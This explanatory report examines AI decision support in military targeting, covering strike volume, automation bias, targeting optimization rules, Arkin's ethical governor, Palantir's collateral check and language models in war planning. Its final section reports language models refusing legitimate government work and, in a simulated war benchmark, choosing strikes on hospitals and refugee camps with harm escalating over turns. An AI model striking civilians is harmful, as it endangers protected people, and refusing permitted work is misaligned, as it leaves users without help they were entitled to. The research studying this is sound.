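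Understanding is also hard to speed up. Staff who work out a plan themselves learn about the enemy, the civilians and the ways the plan could fail, and they learn much less when a program produces the plan for them. Waiting can create new options, as it did when the gunship reached the convoy in Afghanistan, and it gives civilians time to take shelter or leave.

Supporters of AI reply that faster paperwork frees time for the decision that matters. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people build their understanding throughout the process, not only at the end. Their argument is convincing for planning but less so for chores such as moving detections by hand between systems, which probably taught staff little about civilians.

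How a force uses the time saved in targeting depends on its goals. Human Rights Watch gives the example of ASGARD, a British prototype that soldiers tested in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes, and presented this as a way to double the army's lethality.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that forces consider slowing down at certain points to preserve time for deliberation. A force could build such pauses into its software, for instance by having it hold back a target from approval until a reviewer has looked at a second source. But an army that bought the software to outpace its enemy will be tempted to remove the pauses.

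### Safer strikes and more deaths

The number of civilians a force can expect to kill is the number of strikes multiplied by the average expected civilian deaths per strike. In a hypothetical example, a force without AI carries out 100 strikes with an average of 0.4 expected civilian deaths each, or 40 in all. If AI halves that average to 0.2 but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes, expected deaths rise to 200.

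Total harm stays level only if harm per strike falls by the same factor as the number of strikes rises. With ten times as many strikes, the average would have to fall to 0.04 deaths per strike, a tenth of the original figure. At 0.2 deaths per strike, the force could carry out only 200 strikes before it passed the original total.

This is a problem both for people who think complying with the law is enough and for people who want AI to reduce harm further. A legal screen tests each attack separately, so all 1,000 strikes could pass. A program that looks for the least harmful way to hit each target could also work perfectly while total harm rises fivefold, because it doesn't assess whether the force should hit so many targets.

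In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) applies the same reasoning to mistakes. She argues that even if a developer could prove that its system had a low error rate, it would still put thousands of civilians at risk by proposing targets at an unprecedented rate.

The comparison depends on what the force would have done without AI. If it would have carried out the same 1,000 strikes anyway, at 0.4 deaths each, AI saved 200 lives. The objection applies only to strikes that the software made possible. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck much faster than CSIS thought possible before Maven, which suggests that software can make at least some additional strikes possible.

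More strikes may also shorten a war. Suppose the slower force carries out its 100 strikes every month, killing 40 civilians, and the faster one carries out its 1,000, killing 200. If the slower war lasted ten months, it would kill 400 civilians, and the faster one would have to end within two months to do no worse. Wars also kill through hunger, disease and the collapse of hospitals, so a shorter war could save lives that this calculation leaves out. But a commander can't know in advance whether the extra strikes will make the enemy give up sooner, and can much more easily predict how many civilians those strikes will kill.

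Droege, the chief legal officer of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council in *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight* that history gives little reason to trust promises that new weapons will do less harm. She recalled that promoters had advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. She said that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts had caused the most widespread devastation. Her examples justify scepticism about sales claims, but they don't show how much of the devastation came from the technology, because governments that fight with advanced weapons also choose how many targets to hit and how much harm to accept.

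### Automation bias and human review

Human approval of each target, which supporters of decision support often cite in answer to these worries, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because of automation bias. This bias leads people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In 2003, American Patriot batteries twice fired at coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. An investigation found that training had taught the operators to trust the software.

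Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

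Although the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, they reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when it disagreed with them in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy after it disagreed fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot disagreed at random, so it was usually wrong when it did, because the participants' first answers were usually right.

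The task was hard by design, and participants never learned whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Participants also showed some caution, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

Future officers may do better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets seven to ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tail. An AI program or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

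The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, a difference that hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in the practice rounds against 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. They also were not tired, under fire or reviewing their hundredth target of the day.

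Research outside the military is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did work that matched their jobs, the evidence for the bias was weak or absent.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program mislabels 100 of 1,000 proposed targets and wary reviewers catch half of the errors, so 50 get through. Developers then halve the program's errors to 50, but the reviewers relax and catch only five, so 45 still get through. In this invented example, the loss of vigilance cancels most of the technical improvement.

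One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's recommendation. This reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying it for decisions about force. It may not be enough, because most participants in their experiments deferred to the robot even though they had committed to an answer before it gave one.

People seem more guarded when a machine gives openly moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a program could understand right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But targeting software rarely presents its output as moral advice. It labels a man as a fighter or estimates three deaths, and the user may treat the output as a fact.

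People can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's output, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. In Kabul, no AI misled the people who watched Ahmadi's car. Keeping the decision with a person protects civilians only if that person decides well, so critics need to show that AI makes human decisions worse, not merely that it makes mistakes.

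### What critics want governments to do

The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British disarmament group, share most of these concerns but ask for different things.

The Red Cross accepts decision support that informs human judgement without replacing it, and thinks AI could help forces choose weapons that cause less incidental harm. It wants users to check every output against other available sources, and forces to review how the software performed after attacks and suspend it if they find problems with reliability, safety or legal compliance. It wants a complete ban on a few uses, including any role in nuclear command and control. It would also forbid target recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

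In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure that systems are predictable, reliable and explainable, that their data doesn't come from human rights violations, and that the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can mentally handle. The group fears that protection will otherwise gradually weaken as armies get used to less judgement and accept probabilities in its place.

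Article 36 wants states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules are in place. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, add that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. In response to the claim that AI could protect civilians, they argue that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm seen in real conflicts, where the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation.

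Neither call makes clear how much it would forbid. If an analyst confirms a tank that Maven has outlined in yellow, AI may or may not count as "the basis" for the decision. A narrow reading would allow almost every current system to continue as long as someone approved the decision, while a broad one would end most of Maven's work on targets.

Governments seem far from agreeing on either reading. They held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a possible route to a permanent forum, but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

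### Protective uses

A broad moratorium could also stop work on tools that help civilians. Zhou and Greipl want armies to invest in AI designed specifically to protect civilians, which they say hardly exists. Such AI could map how a city's services depend on each other, so that planners can see which hospitals would lose power if they bombed a substation. Human Rights Watch's demand might allow such tools, since a warning about a hospital isn't a basis for an attack.

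Governments could write that difference into a rule that lets software flag reasons against a strike but not recommend one. If the software wrongly flags a strike, the force might lose a target or some time, but a wrong recommendation can lead it to kill a family. The rule would also limit the growth in strikes, because people would still have to find the targets.

The rule would have its own drawbacks. It would forbid software that finds missile launchers before they fire, even though such software can save civilians on the other side of the front. A program that warns of civilians can also mislead a crew when it gives no warning. If it has warned them on 50 earlier strikes, they may take the absence of a warning on the next one as proof that the building is empty. Zhou and Greipl add that no tool can repair an unlawful targeting policy, and that AI may only spread the policy's effects faster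 and more widely.

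## How each goal is written into a targeting system

Suppose a force wants to cut off an enemy brigade's fuel. Military tanker trucks carry the fuel to the front from a depot in a town. Staff officers find three ways to interrupt the supply and give each a score for military value and a forecast of civilian deaths. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Option | Military value | Expected civilian deaths |
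|---|---|---|
| A: bomb the depot by day | 10 | 4 |
| B: bomb the depot at night | 9.5 | 1 |
| C: bomb the trucks on the open road | 8 | 0.2 |

An expected 0.2 deaths means five such strikes would kill one civilian on average. Each option targets a military objective, and none would cause excessive harm for its value, so all three pass the tests of distinction and proportionality when a lawyer considers them one at a time. A program that recommends one of them needs a further rule, which depends on what the force wants the program to achieve.

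### Constraints and objectives

An objective is what a program maximizes or minimizes, and a constraint is a limit it must not cross. For people who think complying with the law is enough, the law is the constraint. A program that only screens for legality would show all three options without ranking them. If it also ranks them by military value, it picks A. It would still pick A if the night raid scored 9.99 and killed nobody, because expected deaths no longer count once an option has passed the legal test.

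The law has to be a constraint, because a high enough value can outweigh a penalty. Suppose a fourth option is to bomb a working hospital where the brigade's commander is having surgery. This option has a value of 14 and an expected 20 civilian deaths. A constraint removes it whatever its value. If the developer instead subtracted a tenth of a point for each expected death, the hospital would score 12, while the depot by day would score only 9.6. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), which is about business rather than war, treats a decision that breaks a binding constraint as infeasible, not just low-scoring.

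People who want AI to reduce harm further can include civilian deaths in the objective. The simplest way is to score each lawful option as its military value minus *w* times its expected civilian deaths, where *w* is how much military value the force would give up to avoid one expected death. Moving from A to B gives up half a point and avoids three expected deaths, or about 0.17 points per death. Moving from B to C gives up 1.5 points and avoids 0.8 expected deaths, or 1.875 points per death. The program picks A if *w* is below about 0.17, B if it is between 0.17 and 1.875, and C if it is higher.

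Critics object that nobody can justify an exact weighting of lives against military value. This example doesn't need one, because B ranks first at any *w* from 0.2 to 1.8. Other cases will be closer, and in those somebody's choice of *w* will decide who is in danger. *A Mathematical Framework* calls such weights "governance decisions, not hidden model parameters", and recommends that accountable authorities approve and regularly review them.

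A weighted score can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a raid at dawn has a value of 8.6 and 0.7 expected deaths. It is less harmful than B and more valuable than C, so some commanders might prefer it to both. But it scores higher than B only if *w* is above 3, and higher than C only if *w* is below 1.2, so no weight ranks it first.

### Tolerance as a stand-in for "feasible"

People who think the law already requires minimizing harm would want the program to pick the least harmful option among those whose military value is close to the best available. If the rule tolerates a value up to 5 percent below the best, an option needs at least 9.5, so A and B qualify and the program picks B. With no tolerance it picks A, and with 20 percent it picks C.

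The tolerance defines what counts as "feasible". On this view, A stops being lawful once B is feasible, so the tolerance belongs with the legal constraints. An official who sees further harm reduction as a policy choice could set *w* to zero, but couldn't remove the tolerance without dropping a legal duty.

American procedure already contains a similar step. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's collateral damage instruction (2015), staff confirm the target, look for civilians within the weapon's reach, and then consider whether another weapon or method would reduce the damage and "still accomplish the mission". They estimate casualties only if no alternative would do both.

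A fixed tolerance can give strange results near its limit. If the staff scored the night raid at 9.4, the program would switch to A, which would kill three more people, because of a tenth of a point. Nobody can measure the value of a fuel depot that precisely. The tolerance should be at least as wide as the likely error in the scores, or the program will choose attacks that kill more people for a military advantage that may not exist.

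A fixed tolerance also ignores how many lives are at stake. A system with a 5 percent tolerance would give up 5 percent of the military value to avoid a hundredth of an expected death, but wouldn't give up 6 percent to save 30 people. Wolf's definition of feasibility, which weighs the humanitarian benefit of a precaution against its military disadvantage, is closer to a weighted score.

A casualty cut-off adds a limit on deaths only. A program that maximizes value picks B if the cut-off is one, and A if it is 30, the cut-off used in the 2003 Iraq war. If the cut-off is zero, even C needs a superior's approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses such cut-offs to test language models.

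### Software that doesn't choose

Some critics oppose having a program optimize for either goal. It can instead estimate the harm from each option and leave the choice to a person. It can still remove some options without weighing lives against military value. For example, a daytime raid with a smaller bomb, worth 9 points and expected to kill two people, is worse than B on both counts, so the program can remove it. It would keep A, B and C because each is better than the others in some respect.

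The software still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide that the depot is worth 10 and the trucks 8. If the program supplies those scores, it has already made part of the commander's decision.

A system may also turn the legal constraint itself into a score. A program can look up whether a building is on a no-strike list, but it can't look up whether a strike would be excessive. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a simulated officer and an AI assistant assess proportionality together, and the model turns their work into a score. With many civilians nearby, trust between the two collapsed, and the score was positive for only 44 percent of the mission. The model treated this as failing the legal test, so the strike had to be delayed or changed. The result is cautious, but whether a strike would kill too many civilians doesn't depend on how much an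 officer trusts the software.

### Error weights and base rates

All of these rules depend on the depot having been correctly identified. That identification may have come from a classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that machine-learning systems work by statistical inference, so some margin of error is unavoidable. The developer has to decide how to balance wrongful strikes on civilian buildings against missed military buildings.

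Suppose a force considers a wrongful strike 19 times as bad as a missed target. If *p* is the probability that a building is military, the expected loss from striking it is 19 × (1 − *p*), and the expected loss from leaving it alone is *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 95 percent, so the force should strike only above that probability. The threshold would be 50 percent if the force considered the errors equally bad, and 99 percent if it considered a wrongful strike 99 times as bad.

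The law doesn't specify the 19, so two developers who aim only for legal compliance could choose different thresholds. A force that wants to reduce harm further can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more real targets.

When real targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 buildings in a town are military, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the military buildings (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of the civilian ones (its specificity). It would flag 45 military buildings and about 48 civilian ones.

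For 95 percent of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only two or three of the 950 civilian buildings. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.25 percent.

The same classifier would do well near a front line where 800 of 1,000 vehicles are military. It would flag 720 correctly and 10 wrongly, so nearly 99 percent of its flags would be right. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticizes opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple, easily derived measure. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises a single accuracy figure without saying where the system achieved it.

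The confidence figure on the screen can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of the classifier's training photographs show military buildings. If the classifier reports 95 percent confidence that a building is military, the evidence favours "military" by 19 to 1. But civilian buildings in the town outnumber military ones by 19 to 1, which cancels out that evidence and leaves a 50 percent probability that the building is military. Unless someone adjusts the program for the town, a commander who follows the 95 percent rule will strike a building that is just as likely to be civilian.

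A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the classifier's. If reviewers with the same accuracy examine the flagged buildings using different evidence, about 41 military buildings and two civilian ones remain flagged, which comes close to the 95 percent target. If they use the same outdated map as the classifier, they may repeat its mistakes.

### Deaths missing from the data

A program that minimizes expected deaths has to forecast them, and the obvious way to build the forecast is to train it on records of past strikes. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) shows how misleading those records can be. The two journalists visited the sites of 103 air strikes in three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held. They interviewed witnesses, searched the wreckage, compared satellite images and mapped the houses where fighters had lived.

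"The Uncounted", a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation, found that one in five of the coalition airstrikes it examined in Iraq had killed civilians. That rate was 31 times as high as the American-led coalition's own, which acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

Some of this gap may arise because all three areas were inhabited, while the coalition's total presumably included many strikes in open country. Iraqi aircraft may also have carried out some of the strikes. But coalition analysts matched the sites against their own logs and judged 30 to be probable coalition strikes. Six of those 30 had killed civilians, which is again one in five. The sample also left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been the worst.

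If the coalition had missed the same share of deaths everywhere, the program would still rank the options correctly by harm, and the force could raise *w* to make up for the shortfall. But nobody has reason to expect an even undercount, because a drone may film people in a street and miss a family asleep under a roof. If the records show 0.2 deaths for a kind of strike that actually kills three people, a program that minimizes recorded deaths will prefer it to a strike correctly recorded as killing one.

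Some records are wrong about who died. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It posted a video of the strike online, describing the target as a car-bomb factory, and counted the four dead as Islamic State until the journalists raised the case. A program trained on this record would treat the strike as a success and might search for similar houses.

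In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. Collateral damage estimates assume the target has been identified correctly, so they can't predict such deaths. The Joint Chiefs' estimation method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passers-by and drivers.

A developer can correct for some of this by including the chance that the target has been misidentified. Suppose the tanker trucks in option C hold ten people and have a 10 percent chance of being civilian. That adds one expected civilian death, raising the total from 0.2 to 1.2, and cuts the expected military value from 8 to 7.2. If the staff are sure about the depot, B is now better than C on both counts. The correction is easy to write, but it requires an honest estimate of how often the force misidentifies targets, and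 the coalition's records couldn't provide one.

Casualty forecasts can also be too high. Defense Daily quotes an argument for checking for errors in both directions, because a model that overstates casualties stops commanders from carrying out strikes they could safely make. Better records would also help people mainly concerned with military freedom of action.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to turn many of these rules into working code. In 2009 he and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed drones, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the drone's controller and its weapons and checks each attack in four steps:

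1. It checks that the drone has identified the target with enough certainty for the mission.
2. It blocks the attack if it would break any prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement.
3. It allows an attack only if the rules of engagement require one.
4. It searches for a weapon and release point that limit the harm.

The system stores prohibitions from the law of war in permanent memory, and two people must authorize any change to them. Rules of engagement apply only to the current mission. This separates legal duties from policies that a commander can withdraw.

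For proportionality, the prototype used a table that matched each of five levels of military necessity to the amount of collateral damage it justified. The lowest level justified none, the middle level a medium amount, and the highest level a high amount. The developers described these values as hypothetical. For a real system, someone would have to choose the values, because the law doesn't specify them.

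In one simulation, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor moved the release point of a 500-pound bomb until neither building would be damaged, though people in the taxi might still die.

In another, the software blocked an attack on soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery. As a shortcut, the programmers had forbidden strikes on any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the code listed this as a rule from the law of war. The rule was stricter than the law, because under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, being close to a protected site doesn't by itself rule out an attack on a lawful target.

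The governor starts with the most effective weapon and finds its least harmful release point. If the expected harm is acceptable, it stops and never tries a weaker weapon. Suppose options A, B and C used three different weapons, with the most effective one in A. If four deaths were acceptable, the governor would pick A without considering B. But if the options were three release points for the same bomb, and all of them would destroy the target, it would pick C. The developers wanted to minimize collateral damage, but their code does so only among release points for the same weapon, and it tries weapons in order of effectiveness.

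Arkin has since worked on measuring such systems. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts for a programme on the ethical readiness of autonomous weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score that combines a number with an optional letter. Zero means the planned use is illegal, one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers show improvement over that minimum. The letters stand for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. An A means the system deliberately reduces civilian harm and accepts some sacrifice to do so, as Walzer wanted.

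This notation makes the legal minimum required and further harm reduction optional. People who think the law already requires minimizing harm would have the number cover much of what earns an A.

### MinAI and MaxAI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that designs like the governor are meant to do too much. They call these "maximally-just" AI, or MaxAI, because the machine reasons about everything that is permitted, forbidden or required, including proportionality. Their alternative is "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which can only stop an attack that people have ordered.

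People choose a MinAI weapon's target through the normal process. If the weapon's sensors find an unexpected red cross, protected site or sign of surrender in the target area, it calls off the attack and records why. Its rules are few and fixed, so it has little to interpret. Galliott and Scholz think MaxAI's more complex reasoning creates more chances for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. They consider MinAI morally required and MaxAI optional, though it may do good.

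They also relied on weaknesses in 2018 AI, many of which have since shrunk. Their point about conflicting interests still holds, because a more capable program still needs someone to specify how much military value a civilian life is worth.

MinAI would allow the daytime raid, the night raid and the attack on the trucks, since none of them involves a protected symbol or a surrender. It covers only part of the rule of distinction and doesn't address proportionality or less harmful alternatives. Because this is less than the legal minimum, a force would still need people or other software to meet the rest of its duties. MinAI also couldn't have saved Razzo's family, because a private house carries no protected symbol.

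The detector's advantage is that it can't start an attack, so a false alarm can only stop one. Suppose one strike in 1,000 would hit an unexpected protected site, and the detector wrongly reports a site in 1 percent of the others. Over 1,000 strikes, it would stop about ten lawful attacks for every unlawful one. Losing 1 percent of strikes may be acceptable if it spares a hospital, but a commander whose troops needed one of those ten strikes might want the detector switched off.

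### Recognizing protected emblems

An enemy could exploit MinAI by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. This is illegal, but some forces would do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems, so if staff check with the Red Cross and learn that a marking is false, they can approve the attack beforehand.

Subtler tricks might also work. One research team put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and a classifier misclassified every one as a speed-limit sign. In principle, someone could hide a red cross from a weapon in the same way, or paint one that only a machine would detect. But a second team tested the altered signs on a system that first had to find them in the scene, and it recognized them every time. The first team had cropped its images by hand, which made the attack look more effective than it would be in the field. Galliott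 and Scholz want developers everywhere to share emblem images and code so that they can find such weaknesses.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers and other humanitarian actors. Protected emblems seem to be either missing from the training data or treated as background.

A program trained mostly on data about fighting can also misclassify aid groups as military. These groups travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. Many display their own logos, which aren't among the emblems the Geneva Conventions protect.

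The article proposes a pass/fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. This test fits all four positions, since deliberately attacking people or objects that display the emblem is a war crime. Testers would have to decide how much proof to require. If a program makes no mistakes in 300 varied trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about one emblem in 100. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

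*A Next Generation Protective Emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, suggests changing the emblem as well, so that weapon sensors can detect it where a painted cross isn't visible. An article in Just Security supports the idea but argues that it is too difficult technically to adopt quickly, and proposes starting with existing emblems.

### The settings in Palantir's collateral check

A military can change the goal of its targeting software without rewriting the code. In Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, for example, the customer chooses the search radius, the data and the number of checks.

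Suppose a clinic is 250 metres from the fuel depot. A search with a 300-metre radius finds it, but one with a 200-metre radius misses it, so the user sees no warning and has no reason to consider waiting until night or using a smaller bomb. Both searches run the same program, and neither setting is labelled with a goal, but the wider radius gives civilians more protection.

The right search radius depends on the weapon. For each weapon, the Joint Chiefs' method gives a hazard distance that combines the reach of the blast and fragments with the likely errors in aiming and in locating the target. A force could set this distance as the minimum search radius, so that the search always covers the area the weapon endangers. A user who wanted to reduce harm further could still choose a larger radius.

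The choice of data matters just as much. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Palantir sees potential in supplementing outdated no-strike lists with phone locations, social media posts, and photos and videos from aid groups. A family sheltering in an empty school might appear in such data long before anyone updated the list. But phone locations are unreliable if the power has failed or residents have switched off their phones, so the software shouldn't treat a lack of signals as proof that a building is empty.

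How often the check runs also affects what it finds. A check run when staff add the depot to a target list may be weeks old by the time of the strike. Another just before weapon release could catch people who have moved in since. Palantir's *Target Workbench*, which describes the company's wider targeting application, mentions alerts about how quickly intelligence goes out of date. Such an alert could prompt a new check, or a force could leave a busy operator to decide whether to run one.

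If a program searches for civilians only around a target and relies on the same faulty records that misidentified it, widening the search will not catch the mistake. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 reportedly resulted from old data that identified the school as a military base, according to Völkerrechtsblog. To catch such an error, a check would have to look for civilians at the target itself, using newer and independent evidence.

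Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, told the BBC that military customers are responsible for how its platforms are used (interview republished by MyJoyOnline). The customer does choose the radius, but the company decides which settings exist, what their defaults are, and whether a user can skip a check. Those decisions matter most when an operator has no time to change the settings.

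## How language models are trained for military use, and who sets their limits

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and answers written requests. How it answers a request for targeting advice depends on how its developers trained it and on the instructions that the military or a contractor adds, and nobody can fully predict the answer. The model has no setting for civilian harm like the search radius in Palantir's check, which is a number that a customer can see and change.

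Suppose a planner asks a model to plan the daytime raid on the fuel depot, which is expected to kill four people. A night raid would have almost the same military value and is expected to kill one. The model could refuse, write the plan but warn that the raid may break the rule on precautions, or write the plan and present the night raid alongside it, with casualty estimates for both.

### Refusals, warnings and alternatives

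Refusals are the easiest to test, because a tester can send a model unlawful orders and count how many it refuses. Mavi and colleagues did this in 2025 to measure how well a model follows the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute says this method is helpful but may be too narrow, because many dangerous decisions in war aren't plainly illegal.

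It makes sense for a model to refuse a request for a strike on a refugee camp. If it refuses to help with the depot, the planner is left without a casualty estimate, the night raid, or a warning that there is a clinic nearby, and he may go ahead using other tools.

Refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the CDC's access to suit its work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Armed forces would probably encounter such refusals far more often, because so much of their routine work concerns weapons and attacks.

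A warning leaves the decision with the planner, but it only works if he reads it. If a model attaches legal cautions to every plan, its users will start to skip them, as crews do with frequent alarms. Suggesting the night raid is easier for the planner because the better plan is already on the screen, but the model then needs accurate information about whether aircraft are free that night and whether the brigade will have collected its fuel by then. Language models sometimes invent facts, and a made-up claim that nobody is at the depot after dark could get people killed.

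People who think the law already requires minimizing harm would want the model to always look for an alternative, while those who distrust optimization would prefer a warning.

### How developers shape a model's answers

Developers can influence these answers at several points. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Alignment training is meant to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do.

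Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker forms of some of these safeguards. Its monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or change the model's behaviour. The usage policy binds users only by contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't directly see how the military uses the model. Training is therefore the only safeguard that still affects the model's answers once it is running on a military system.

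A contractor can also train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which developers call fine-tuning. Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to make Defense Llama, a model for generating courses of action and analysing adversaries. Drinkall lists it among American military projects from November 2024. Depending on which answers the trainers reward, fine-tuning could teach a model to stop refusing military requests, to search for less harmful plans, or both.

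COA-GPT, a test of how well language models draft military plans, assesses speed, fit with strategy and response to a commander's input. Training that rewarded only those qualities would not teach a model to favor the night raid, and might teach it to leave that option out when the commander had asked for a daytime raid.

### Drinkall's simulated war

Drinkall's own benchmark tests what models choose when they have many options and nobody gives them an unlawful order. In each simulation, one language model plays all six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasts 14 turns. Each turn, every country may take up to three actions from a list of 30, which includes diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of air strike. Five of the strikes are on military targets such as airbases, and five are on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and the military.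 The other five are on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city.

He ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. To measure harm, he gave each kind of dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real incidents. A bridge counted as five deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

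| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns can take 252 actions, and even Llama's strikes on civilian targets made up only about 1.4 percent of that maximum. That is still far too many, because attacking a refugee camp is a war crime however rarely it happens. The difference in civilian strikes between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant, but 30 runs per model were too few to distinguish GPT-4o's average from either model's. The models hardly differed on dual-use targets, and region made little difference to civilian strikes.

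All three models also chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike averaged 16.5 in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model one question at a time would miss this increase, but a military planning assistant would normally work through many steps with its user.

Drinkall concludes that a force choosing between models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The models in his study are now old, so his numbers are a poor guide to current systems. He never meant them to predict behaviour in a real war. Half of the actions on his list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, so nobody knows whether officers would have done better in the same game. He tested only unmodified models, though he suspects that retraining them for military use would leave some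 of these tendencies in place.

The benchmark also counts every strike on a given type of target as the same number of deaths, so a model can't improve its score by hitting the same bridge at night. The test therefore shows whether a model stays within the rule of distinction and how harmful its chosen targets are, but not whether it looks for the least harmful way to attack a lawful target. A successor could offer each target in several versions, like the day and night raids on the depot, and have military officers play the same scenarios.

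### The January 2026 memorandum

Policymakers as well as engineers decide which of these behaviours a military model should have. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) gave its officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Pete Hegseth, who signed it, also ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under such contracts, a supplier could no longer forbid the Pentagon to use its model for a kind of attack that the law allows.

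This turns the view that complying with the law is enough into a contract term, at least for suppliers. The term covers what the customer may do with a model and leaves open what the model should recommend. A department with "any lawful use" in all its contracts could still order a model that ranks the night raid first, and could write that requirement into the specification as it would a missile's range.

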